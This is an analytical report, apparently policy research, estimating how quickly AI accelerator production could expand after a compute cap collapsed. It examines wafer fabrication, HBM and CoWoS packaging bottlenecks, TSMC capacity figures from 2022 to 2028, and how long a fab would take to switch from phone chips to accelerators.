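# How fast AI chip production could surge if a compute cap collapsed

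## How AI accelerators are made, and two ways to break a cap on them

An AI accelerator is a chip package that does the calculations for training and running AI models. It combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply the dies with data. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use, and Google, Amazon and AMD design many of the others. None of the four owns a factory that can make them, so they buy the manufacturing from a short chain of specialist firms, most of them in Taiwan and South Korea.

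Training the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of accelerators, so these chips are an obvious target for international controls. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the AI computing power that states or companies may hold, build or use. No such cap is in force, but several groups have drafted agreements that contain one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to one Nvidia H100, an accelerator that went on sale in 2022. If a cap collapsed, the time other states had to react would depend partly on how fast the industry could make new accelerators.

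### From blank wafer to working server

Manufacturing starts with a blank wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Five firms sell about 90 percent of the world's silicon wafers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of choke points in the supply chain. Japan is a leading source of the wafers and of the chemicals, photoresists and substrates used in later steps, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

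A fabrication plant, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time by depositing a film, printing a pattern on it with light and etching away the unwanted material. Current accelerators use leading-edge nodes, the processes of about 5 nanometres and below, whose finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC does nearly all of the fabrication, and *Methodology*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts its share of world capacity at these nodes between 85 and 95 percent. Samsung also runs leading-edge logic fabs, and Intel is trying to win outside customers for its own.

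ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, says manufacturing cycles range from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months, depending on the complexity of the process and of the assembly and testing that follow. Leading-edge logic uses some of the most complex processes, so three months or more in the fab alone is a reasonable estimate. Wafers spend most of that time waiting in queues, according to EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website. A fab could therefore finish accelerator wafers somewhat sooner by moving them to the front of every queue, but this would delay its other wafers.

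The memory comes from other factories. HBM consists of vertically stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung share the market with Micron of the United States. Once a memory wafer has its circuits, the maker etches holes through the silicon and fills them with copper so that signals can travel up and down the stack. It then forms solder bumps on the front of the wafer, grinds the wafer thin from the back, adds bumps there too and stacks the dies (Hsu, 2025, based on TrendForce and SK Hynix information). One stacking method presses and heats each layer in turn at more than 300°C, which lengthens the cycle. Another melts the solder at a lower temperature and then fills the gaps with moulding compound.

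All of this makes HBM slower and more wasteful to produce than ordinary memory. I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* reports estimates by TrendForce, a market-research firm, that compare HBM with DDR5, the standard memory in servers. An HBM die is 35 to 45 percent larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity, and its yield, the share of chips that work, is 20 to 30 percent lower. HBM takes more than two quarters to make, from wafer start to final packaging, one and a half to two months longer than DDR5.

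Packaging joins logic and memory. Workers first test the finished logic wafer and cut it into dies, which takes one to four weeks by Epoch AI's estimate. An advanced packaging line then uses TSMC's CoWoS method to join the dies to the HBM stacks on one base layer and mount the assembly on a substrate, a small board that connects the package to the outside. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more weeks. TSMC has roughly 90 percent of advanced packaging. Intel offers a rival method, EMIB, and analysts on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) asked whether customers might move to it, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative to TSMC at comparable scale or yield.

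Other companies then mount the accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. This is the least concentrated part of the chain. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), the work is done in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico, and its many components make it much harder to trace. Servers also need many networking and power management chips made on mature nodes, which are older and less demanding manufacturing processes.

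Adding the steps gives a rough minimum for a cold start. Logic takes three months in the fab, up to a month for testing and dicing, and two months for packaging, or five to six months in total. HBM takes longer. If the two quarters it takes end with the finished memory stack, packaging adds another eight weeks, and a wafer started today reaches a server after about eight months.

### Output follows the scarcest step

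Every accelerator needs logic dies, memory stacks and a place on a packaging line, and a surplus of one cannot stand in for a shortage of another. If each step's capacity is expressed as the number of accelerators it could supply, the rule is:

output = min(logic, HBM, packaging)

The monthly figures below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Logic | HBM | Packaging | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
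| Starting point | 100,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Logic doubles | 200,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| HBM rises by half | 100,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| HBM and packaging both rise by half | 100,000 | 90,000 | 120,000 | 90,000 |

Doubling the supply of logic chips does not raise accelerator output, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest input. Raising the HBM supply by half increases output by only a third, because packaging then becomes the limit.

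A designer can also shift the bottleneck away from memory, without any new factory, by putting less memory in each accelerator. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM and its B200 carries 192. The memory in the table's first row, about 17 million gigabytes a month, is enough for 60,000 B300s or 90,000 B200s. A company that needed as many accelerators as possible quickly might therefore go back to the B200, although each chip would be worse at work that needs a lot of memory. Packaging failures also reduce output, because they waste the logic die and the memory inside the package. A 95 percent packaging yield turns 60,000 sets of parts into 57,000 working accelerators.

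The scarcest step has changed more than once in the past two years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98 percent of all CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the next, so packaging was then the limit. Their share of CoWoS later fell to about 85 percent, while their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory rose to 97 percent by the end of 2025. Most of TSMC's advanced logic wafers went into phones and other products that year, and the four companies took only about a tenth. By 2026 logic wafers were scarce too, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers and memory as the binding constraints.

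The rule does not apply in this form to accelerators without HBM. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, the WSE-3, which the American company Cerebras makes from an entire wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer itself. Production depends mostly on the supply of logic wafers. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, in a deal worth more than $10 billion. Inspectors enforcing a cap would miss these chips if they monitored only HBM and packaging.

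For conventional accelerators, the rule helps whoever enforces a cap, because a verified limit on any one of the three steps limits total output. A producer that wants to surge has to expand every step that lacks spare capacity.

### Two ways to break a cap

A stockpile breakout uses accelerators that already exist. A state might expel inspectors from its declared data centres and use the chips there for forbidden work, or switch on chips that it never declared. A production breakout makes new accelerators, in factories that the cap had limited, shut or placed under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten draw a similar distinction when they divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks. Two of these, finding hidden chips and keeping monitored facilities from violating the rules, concern existing chips. The third, "preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition", concerns new ones.

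Koopmanschap and Barten judge chip production easier to police, since there are only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers, and a covert fab able to make frontier chips is infeasible today. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres. Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Public information links 15.7 million of these to particular companies. Of the rest, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and smaller firms or unidentified owners hold nearly 3.4 million.

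Half-finished chips fall between the two. A logic die waiting for its memory does not yet count towards any stock, but is only two or three months away from it. A treaty has to specify which group such chips belong to, and a limit on completed accelerators alone would leave them out.

A stock of accelerators also shrinks over time unless factories replace it. Accelerators run hot for long periods, and parts of them fail. Owners probably retire them more often before that happens, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can do more computing by replacing old ones. The notes to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, give AI chips a life cycle of "only a few years", compared with many years of output from a chip factory.

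Suppose that accelerators last four years. If a cap allows a state to hold 4 million H100-equivalents, keeping the stock at that level takes 1 million new ones every year. A cap on stocks alone therefore leaves factories running, with trained staff and working supply lines that a state could use for a production breakout. If the cap instead limits production to 1 million a year and ignores stocks, holdings will move towards 4 million whatever their starting size. If production stopped completely, a quarter of an evenly aged stock would reach the end of its life each year and nothing would remain after four years, so the threat of a stockpile breakout would fade by itself.

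A new accelerator counts for several H100-equivalents, so as chips improve, a state needs fewer and fewer wafers to replace retired chips and keep its stock constant. Part of its logic capacity then falls idle or goes to other products. If the treaty lets the plants stand, the state could use that spare capacity for a breakout. The If Anyone Builds It notes recommend tighter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips, largely because the equipment lasts longer. They warn that a country could join the treaty, build up a supply chain as a member in good standing, and then withdraw.

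### Warning time and surge capacity

Warning time is the time between the first detectable sign of a breakout and its success. The sign might be an order for lithography machines, a change in a memory plant's output or the departure of inspectors. A breakout succeeds when the state has enough computing power to do what the cap forbids, so the timing depends on the cap's purpose as much as on the factories.

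Warning time is useful only to the extent that it exceeds the time other states need to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) formalizes this in a game-theoretic model of a pause between two AI rivals, in which the leader's window for response equals the time its rival would need to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own work. If catching up takes twelve months and restarting takes four, the leader has eight months.

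That window can shrink even while everyone complies. AI capabilities stand still during the pause, but if installed computing power keeps growing, a violator could catch up faster with every month that passes. In the model's simulations, the last review that the pause can survive comes at month 18.9 if compute doubles every six months, and at month 10.9 if it doubles every three. The exact dates depend on the model's assumptions, but the effect requires only that factories keep adding to the stock. This is a reason to limit production even where nobody suspects cheating. Calculating how much warning a limit on factories gives compared with a limit on stocks first requires evidence from actual expansions.

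Surge capacity, the other quantity in that calculation, is the extra output that existing and restartable factories could reach within a given time. Any estimate has to state that time, because a country with idle cleanrooms but no tools to put in them has almost no surge capacity over six months and perhaps a great deal over two years.

### Four speeds of expansion

Finishing the accelerators already in the pipeline takes weeks to a few months. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 show $8.8 billion of work in process, at manufacturing cost. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory to data-centre chips and estimates that Nvidia's accelerators consumed $13.4 billion of components in the last quarter of 2025. Based on those figures, the work in process equals six or seven weeks of consumption. This excludes wafers still inside TSMC's fabs, which enter Nvidia's books only on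 delivery.

Completing this pipeline keeps output flowing but does not by itself raise the rate, because the scarcest step still limits it. The exception is when unfinished goods have piled up in front of a bottleneck, since relieving it would release a burst of accelerators. *From Latency to Reaction*, by the industry association SEMI, reports such a case, in which a shortage of CoWoS capacity was holding up semi-finished products.

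A running production line can switch products within months, or within about a year if the product is new to the line. TSMC is already converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work in Tainan and shifting capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes. Memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but TrendForce (2024) found that earlier generations of HBM needed at least two quarters to reach stable yields. The new product must also go through the whole production cycle, so even a well-rehearsed conversion takes several months to produce finished accelerators. Factories that have stood idle may take longer, since their tools and staff may not be ready to resume work.

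Putting new tools into an existing building takes one to two years. TSMC reported in April 2026 that construction of its second Arizona fab was complete. In October it was still moving in and installing machines, and it expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary of the company's October earnings call. Going from finished building to volume production would therefore take at least fifteen months, even for a firm with the industry's best process, full order books and strong commercial reasons to hurry. An empty building is much less threatening than an equipped production line, and a treaty could reasonably treat the two differently.

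New plants take three to five years. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in April 2026 that a fab needs two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, and repeated that there are "no shortcuts". In October, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028, at most twenty months away. This can be consistent with Wei's estimate because TSMC is adding to a site where it already runs the same process, and it plans capacity with its suppliers well before it tells investors. Part of the construction period may therefore have passed by the time a fab is announced, so anyone who counts warning time from public announcements may have less than three to five years.

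A producer that also has to develop the process must wait longer. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, the generation after the current 2-nanometre one, build the capacity for it and ramp up production.

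## The growth of AI chip supply from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next three years the companies building AI systems bought nearly every accelerator the industry could make. This period is the closest thing to a test of how fast supply can grow when money is hardly a limit. Nvidia's revenue from computing products, almost all of it from accelerators and the servers around them, was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023. It rose to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, according to figures Epoch AI took from the company's accounts.

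Chip prices were far above manufacturing cost throughout this period. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had sold four million chips of its Hopper generation, the H100 and H200, for about $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make. Customers who paid seven times that would presumably have paid more for faster delivery, so output was limited mostly by the factories and their owners' decisions.

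### Packaging capacity, year by year

The boom most visibly strained CoWoS packaging. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI's series starts at the end of 2023 and relies on year-end estimates from the trade press. For later years, TecnoAndroid (2026), an Italian technology site, relays Taiwanese press reports of 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes its 2027 figure to market chatter.

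Cliff Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, said in April 2026 that the company's CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to The Tribune's *TSMC projects 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026). At 80 percent a year, capacity would grow about 19-fold over those five years. If it reaches 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, it was roughly 10,600 or somewhat less at the end of 2022.

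| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,000 | n/a | Worked back from TSMC's stated growth rate |
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | uncertain | Epoch AI, from trade press |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold | Epoch AI, from trade press |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold | Epoch AI, from trade press |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000, or 130,000 | 1.4-fold or 1.9-fold | Epoch AI; Taiwanese press |
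| 2027 | at least 200,000 | 1.5-fold or more | Market chatter, in Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3-fold | Taiwanese press |

The growth column uses the middle of each range, and the last two rows are based on the press figure for 2026. The doubling time for capacity lengthened from about nine months in 2024 to about thirteen in 2025, but the capacity added each year rose from 23,000 wafers a month to about 32,000.

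TSMC has confirmed only growth rates, and it has raised them repeatedly. In 2023 it planned to more than double CoWoS capacity by the end of 2024. A year later it announced growth of over 60 percent a year through 2026, according to AnandTech's *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Every Year Through 2026* (2024). That plan would have raised capacity from the 2023 figure to about 59,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. By Epoch AI's numbers, TSMC passed that level a year early, and it still could not meet demand.

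The two estimates for 2026 imply additions of 30,000 and 60,000 wafers a month. Applying TSMC's 80 percent growth rate to the 2025 figure gives 126,000, close to the press reports. But that rate is a five-year average, and growth in 2024 and 2025 was well above it, so slower growth in 2026 would also be consistent with it. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a market commentary, forecasts that the AP8 packaging plant will pass 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. If few of its lines were running at the end of 2025, AP8 alone would raise the total to around 110,000.

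### Output in H100-equivalents

A compute cap would limit computing power, which grew faster than packaging capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each accelerator into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The annual totals below are sums of the quarterly estimates in that database.

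| Period | H100-equivalents sold | Growth on the year before | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million | n/a | n/a |
| 2023 | 1.29 million | 4.6-fold | 5–6 months |
| 2024 | 5.31 million | 3.1-fold | 7 months |
| January to September 2025 | 9.66 million | 2.8-fold | 8 months |

The database includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, so the 2024 growth figure covers only Nvidia and Google. The 2025 figure compares nine months of that year with the same months of 2024. Most of the underlying estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI trusts its Nvidia numbers most and its Amazon numbers least.

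Epoch AI first fitted a single trend to the whole period and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, a doubling every seven months. In October 2026 it split the period and found that the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. There are weak signs of further slowing, which Epoch AI says may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin generation ships in quantity.

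For a cap, the comparison with the existing stock matters more than the growth rate. In roughly the first seven months of 2025, chip designers sold as much computing power as the database records for 2022, 2023 and 2024 combined. At that rate, the industry could double such a stock in about seven months without any surge in production. The new chips would then have to reach data centres and start running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes that this takes three months, and so estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold.

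Much of the growth came from better chips. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, Nvidia's sales in H100-equivalents rose 5.8-fold. The number of chips rose 2.7-fold, and the switch from the older A100 to the H100, which does about three times as much work, accounted for the rest. The later move to the Blackwell generation raised the computing power of each chip to about 2.5 H100-equivalents for a B200 or B300. The gain per wafer was smaller, because a Blackwell package holds two large logic dies and takes up more room on a packaging wafer. Nvidia used about twice as many CoWoS wafers in 2025 as in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the computing power it sold in the first nine months rose 2.9-fold. That implies a gain of about 40 percent per wafer. The true figure could be somewhat lower or higher, because chips reach customers a couple of months after packaging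 and some stay in inventory.

Supply can still jump sharply in a short time when a new chip design arrives. Broadcom, which manages production of Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, some 65 percent more than in the second. Because the mix also shifted to more powerful models, the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Broadcom could do this in one quarter only because the wafers, memory and packaging slots were already on order.

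Packages are also getting larger. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC plans to produce a CoWoS package in 2028 that has 14 times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure and holds 20 HBM stacks. Fewer of these will fit on a wafer, so wafers per month will become a less reliable measure of how many accelerators are made, though perhaps not of their total computing power.

### Why packaging had to grow and wafers did not

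Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes logic wafers, packaging and HBM as tight relative to demand since 2023. The main constraint shifted from packaging to HBM during 2025, but packaging was still short in July 2026, when TSMC's C.C. Wei said CoWoS packaging capacity was "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

In mid-2025, CoWoS-L packaging was scarce while CoWoS-S inventory was building up. CoWoS-S, the simpler version, joins the chips on a single piece of silicon, and Nvidia used it for the Hopper generation. Blackwell needs CoWoS-L, which suits larger packages with several logic dies. A producer trying to raise output quickly could have used the spare CoWoS-S lines to package older accelerators, if it could get enough memory.

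It is harder to establish whether TSMC had spare leading-edge capacity in 2023, because it does not report how full its lines are at each process. Its total revenue fell that year as phone and PC makers worked through excess stocks, which suggests some spare capacity. There is a stronger hint of it in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped 72,000 wafers of its 3-nanometre process in the first quarter of 2024 and 300,000 in the last, while Hou puts the growth of 3-nanometre capacity at about 25 percent a year. Both can be right only if the lines were far from full at the start of 2024, or if Hou counted capacity in some other way. Nvidia could not have used that spare capacity, since its chips at the time were made on the 5-nanometre family of processes. Shipments from that family rose from 347,000 wafers to 453,000 over the same year, but public figures don't show how much of the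 increase came from new lines and how much from fuller ones.

AI chip designers did not need spare wafer capacity to get more wafers. AI accelerators took only about 7 percent of leading-edge wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that designers could increase their share by outbidding other customers instead of waiting for new factories. They could not do this with CoWoS packaging because almost no one else used it, so the only way to get more was to build more capacity.

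TSMC's forecasts fit this account. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports that the company expects demand for accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold over those four years, or 82 percent a year. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS (2026) gives the same multiple for 2022 to 2027, which would be 62 percent a year. By TrendForce's dates, accelerator wafers and packaging grow at almost the same rate, as expected, because every packaged accelerator needs both. Total wafer capacity could grow much more slowly because other customers gave up part of theirs.

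| TSMC capacity | Stated annual growth | Period | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | more than 80 percent | 2022–2027 | 14 months or less |
| 2-nanometre wafers | 70 percent | 2026–2028 | 16 months |
| 3-nanometre wafers | about 25 percent | 2022–2027 | 37 months |

The growth rate for 2-nanometre production looks almost as high as the rate for packaging, but 2-nanometre production only began in the fourth quarter of 2025, and any process grows quickly in its first years. To support this growth, TSMC is bringing five new fabs into production in 2026, which is an unusually large number. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion, targets record five-fab ramp in 2026* (2026) says the company is doubling the pace at which it adds advanced capacity.

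Packaging lines are also easier to add. They do not need EUV machines, because the silicon base layer in a CoWoS package carries wiring but no transistors, and its features are much coarser than those of a logic die. They also do not need a purpose-built fab. TSMC's AP8 plant is a former display factory that the company bought from the Taiwanese panel maker Innolux in August 2024. If AP8 passes 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, it will have exceeded TSMC's entire 2024 CoWoS capacity a little over two years after the purchase.

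### What set the pace

Equipment was one constraint. Chen reports that lead times for packaging tools were at least seven to nine months in July 2026. Toolmakers were also still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them, which raised fears of late deliveries. TSMC does not say how long it takes to install a tool and prove that it works, but two or three months seems reasonable for a line that copies an existing one. Packaging and testing the first accelerators then takes about eight weeks. On these assumptions, a packaging line that TSMC ordered on the day a cap collapsed would deliver its first accelerators eleven to fourteen months later.

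That estimate would change with the state of the industry. Lead times include time spent waiting in a queue, and the queue was long in 2026 because TSMC and its competitors were all expanding at once. If a cap had kept orders low for years, a toolmaker might ship sooner. But it might also have laid off the engineers and dropped the suppliers it needed to build tools in volume.

Clean-room space was also a constraint, and TSMC got around it at AP8 by converting an existing building. Most of its other options are slower or serve other purposes. Its AP7 site in Chiayi is largely for SoIC, a method of stacking dies directly on each other. Its Arizona plant makes advanced wafers but cannot package them, so TSMC flies them to Taiwan, where all of its own packaging capacity is. TecnoAndroid reports that much of the new capacity in the expansion to 2028 will go to Arizona and AP7. Until the Arizona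 lines open, stopping work at a few sites in Taiwan would stop most of the world's accelerator packaging.

Yield learning, the gradual improvement in the share of working chips as engineers find and fix faults, held back the new product for less than a year. CoWoS-S already had yields of 95 to 99 percent. CoWoS-L began lower, but a change to one of the masks, the stencils that define the circuit pattern, resolved the main problem by late 2024. The headline of a May 2026 article, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen 2026), put the yield above 98 percent. A line that improves from 90 to 98 percent makes 9 percent more accelerators, while a line already at 98 percent can gain at most about 2 percent. In a surge based on well-understood products, yield would matter mainly if a new site or an inexperienced workforce lowered it.

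TSMC's caution is harder to measure. CoWoS lines make almost nothing except AI accelerators, so a slump in AI spending would leave them idle, whereas a leading-edge fab could return to making phone chips. TSMC therefore has good reason to build slightly less packaging capacity than its customers request. Each of its plans since 2023 turned out too small, as one would expect if it feared idle lines more than lost orders. TrendForce (2024) was already relaying a warning that quadrupling CoWoS capacity over three years might not be enough.

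### Packaging outside TSMC

Customers who cannot get capacity at TSMC have started to look elsewhere. TecnoAndroid reports rising demand at Amkor, an American packaging contractor with most of its plants in Asia; ASE, its larger Taiwanese rival; and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips on mature nodes. Some of these firms also do parts of the CoWoS process for TSMC, so part of their expansion adds to TSMC's output rather than competing with it.

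Intel's EMIB-T, a version of its EMIB method, connects neighbouring chips where their edges meet, using small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of a full-size silicon layer under the chips. TecnoAndroid reports that Taiwanese analysts expect Intel's capacity to equal 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. If the forecasts for TSMC hold, that would be at most a tenth of TSMC's capacity in 2027 and about a sixth in 2028. The analysts consider EMIB-T best suited to custom accelerators such as Google's and Amazon's.

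An accelerator designed for CoWoS cannot move to an EMIB-T line until its designers rework the connections between the dies and test the new package, so Intel's lines would help a surge mostly if the customer had prepared for them in advance. Even so, the 2028 figure exceeds TSMC's total CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024, so a production limit that covered only TSMC would leave out substantial capacity by 2028.

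I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore’s Law Slows* quotes an analyst who puts Taiwanese companies' share of the market for data-centre AI packaging at 77 percent in 2024 and expects it to still be near 70 percent in 2030. Excluding HBM assembly, which takes place mainly in South Korea, their 2024 share was 90 percent.

### An upper or a lower bound for a directed surge

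Chip designers earned far more from the accelerator shortage than TSMC did from CoWoS packaging, the step that had caused it. Nvidia took in $111.0 billion from computing products in the nine months to October 2025, while all four leading designers together spent about $8.3 billion on CoWoS in the whole of 2025. TSMC also bore the risk of idle packaging lines. A government that wanted accelerators for strategic reasons could do several things that the market did not do between 2023 and 2025. Most clearly, it could take over that risk by paying for lines in advance and guaranteeing to buy their output. Some private customers have moved in this direction, reportedly offering to finance new production at the memory maker SK Hynix.

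A state could also decide in a day how to divide orders among toolmakers, and it could order the tools before breaking the cap if it could hide the purchase. It could redirect leading-edge wafers from phones without outbidding anyone. On this view, the boom shows how cautious companies respond to urgent customer demand, and a determined government would expand production faster.

The growth from 2023 to 2025 may be an upper bound on how fast production could surge after a cap collapsed. TSMC expanded with tools and materials from Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and elsewhere, and nobody tried to stop it. A state that broke an international cap could lose those suppliers within days. Its chip industry might also be in worse condition than TSMC's was in 2023. TSMC had running lines, experienced staff and expansion plans under way when the orders came, whereas a long cap on production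 would have idled some lines and shrunk their suppliers.

AI chip sales grew fastest in 2023, and that growth would be the hardest to repeat. Quarterly sales rose sixfold that year from about 90,000 H100-equivalents, partly because the H100 happened to be ready and partly because AI used so little of the chip industry's capacity that there was plenty to divert. By late 2025, accelerators already used most CoWoS capacity and nearly all HBM, so little remained to divert at those two steps.

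Percentage growth in the early years is a poor guide to later growth. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024, and the same growth from the 2025 level would add about 110,000 wafers a month in a year. That is nearly twice the addition in the higher estimate for 2026, when TSMC was expanding as fast as it could. The number of wafers a month added each year is a safer guide because it reflects how many tools suppliers can deliver and how many TSMC can install.

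The 2023–2025 boom looks close to an upper bound on the packaging capacity a state could add in roughly the first year after a collapse, because a line ordered after the collapse would barely have begun to produce by then, whoever paid for it. Over two or three years, the boom looks more like a lower bound if the state can still buy foreign tools, because TSMC's plans fell short of demand every time and a government could have underwritten larger ones. A state cut off from foreign toolmakers would probably add less capacity than TSMC did over any period.

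## Switching advanced wafers from phones to accelerators

TSMC's wafer fabs, unlike its CoWoS packaging lines, already make huge numbers of phone and PC processors on the processes that accelerators use. A state that broke a compute cap and controlled such fabs could order them to make accelerator wafers instead.

### How a fab changes products

A leading-edge TSMC fab can make any chip that follows the design rules of the process it is equipped for. Phone designers want long battery life and accelerator designers want the most work from a limited power supply, so both pay for the processes that allow the most calculation per watt. According to the South Korean news report *TSMC, 올해 4분기 3나노 생산량 18만장 예상…엔비디아 등 주문 수요 영향* (김, 2026), Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones use a Qualcomm processor made with TSMC's 3-nanometre family of processes, which TSMC is expanding for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

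A fab runs many products at once. Wafers travel in batches of about 25, and each batch follows its own route through the tools, so phone processors and accelerators often wait in the same queue. To switch, planners start more accelerator batches and fewer phone batches, without moving any tools.

Switching a fab from phone chips to accelerators requires different masks, because each chip design has its own set, and a leading-edge design needs several dozen. If TSMC already makes the accelerator, the masks exist, but a large increase in production might require duplicate sets, which take weeks to make. A fab cannot make accelerators without their masks, so if a cap let fabs keep making phone chips, inspectors could check which masks each fab holds.

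Engineers also adjust the recipes, the settings for exposure, etching and polishing, to suit each product. Accelerators draw far more current than phone chips and usually need more wiring, so a large switch could overload the tools that lay down metal even if the rest of the fab had spare capacity. The two kinds of chip may also come to need different processes. TSMC's next process, A16, moves the power supply to the back of the wafer. According to UDN, C.C. Wei says some accelerators may adopt this feature, while phone chips such as the iPhone's do not need it. A line for A16 would need equipment that a phone line lacks.

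Each product has its own test programme too, and large chips take longer to test. Wei said in July 2026 that some customers' products needed more testers than before and that TSMC did not have enough testers. Moving wafers from phones to accelerators would worsen the shortage.

Contracts are the main obstacle in peacetime. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company now works with customers at least two to three years ahead, and in April he said that TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers" while capacity is tight. A government could override those commitments by decree, but doing so would harm its phone industry and TSMC's reputation.

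All of this assumes the accelerator is already in production. Such a design needs only new wafer starts, so the delay is the five to six months from blank wafer to finished package. Fabs cannot turn phone wafers they have already started into other chips, because the first layers carry the phone chip's pattern.

A new design takes much longer. The design work usually takes years. Making the masks then takes a month or two, the first wafers spend about three months in the fab, and testing and debugging take perhaps two or three more. Production wafers need another five or six months, so the steps after design take roughly a year if the first version works. A fault that requires new masks adds several months.

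A chip is designed for one process family. Nvidia designed the H100 and the Blackwell generation for a 5-nanometre-class process, so a 3-nanometre line cannot make them unless Nvidia redesigns them. If phone makers gave up wafers on a 3-nanometre line, those wafers could be used only for accelerators designed for that process, such as Nvidia's Rubin.

Moving a design to another manufacturer is harder still. Wei told analysts in July that choosing a new foundry, learning its technology, preparing capacity and ramping up takes about five years. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and customers who prepare in advance can switch faster. 김 relays a claim that Tesla's next AI chip reached the final design stage at TSMC one quarter before it did at Samsung, which implies that Tesla was preparing it for both.

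### Who uses the leading-edge lines

TSMC does not publish its capacity at each node, but Taiwanese newspapers regularly print suppliers' estimates. 정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, reports one set of these estimates, and 김 reports another. The mid-2026 figure for 3 nanometres comes from Money.bg's *TSMC разширява агресивно производството на най-модерните си чипове* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of the Taiwanese press.

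| Wafers per month | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 | Mid-2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre family | 120,000–130,000 | about 150,000 | 180,000 | 210,000 | 220,000–250,000 |
| 2-nanometre family | production just starting | 50,000–60,000 | 90,000–100,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 |

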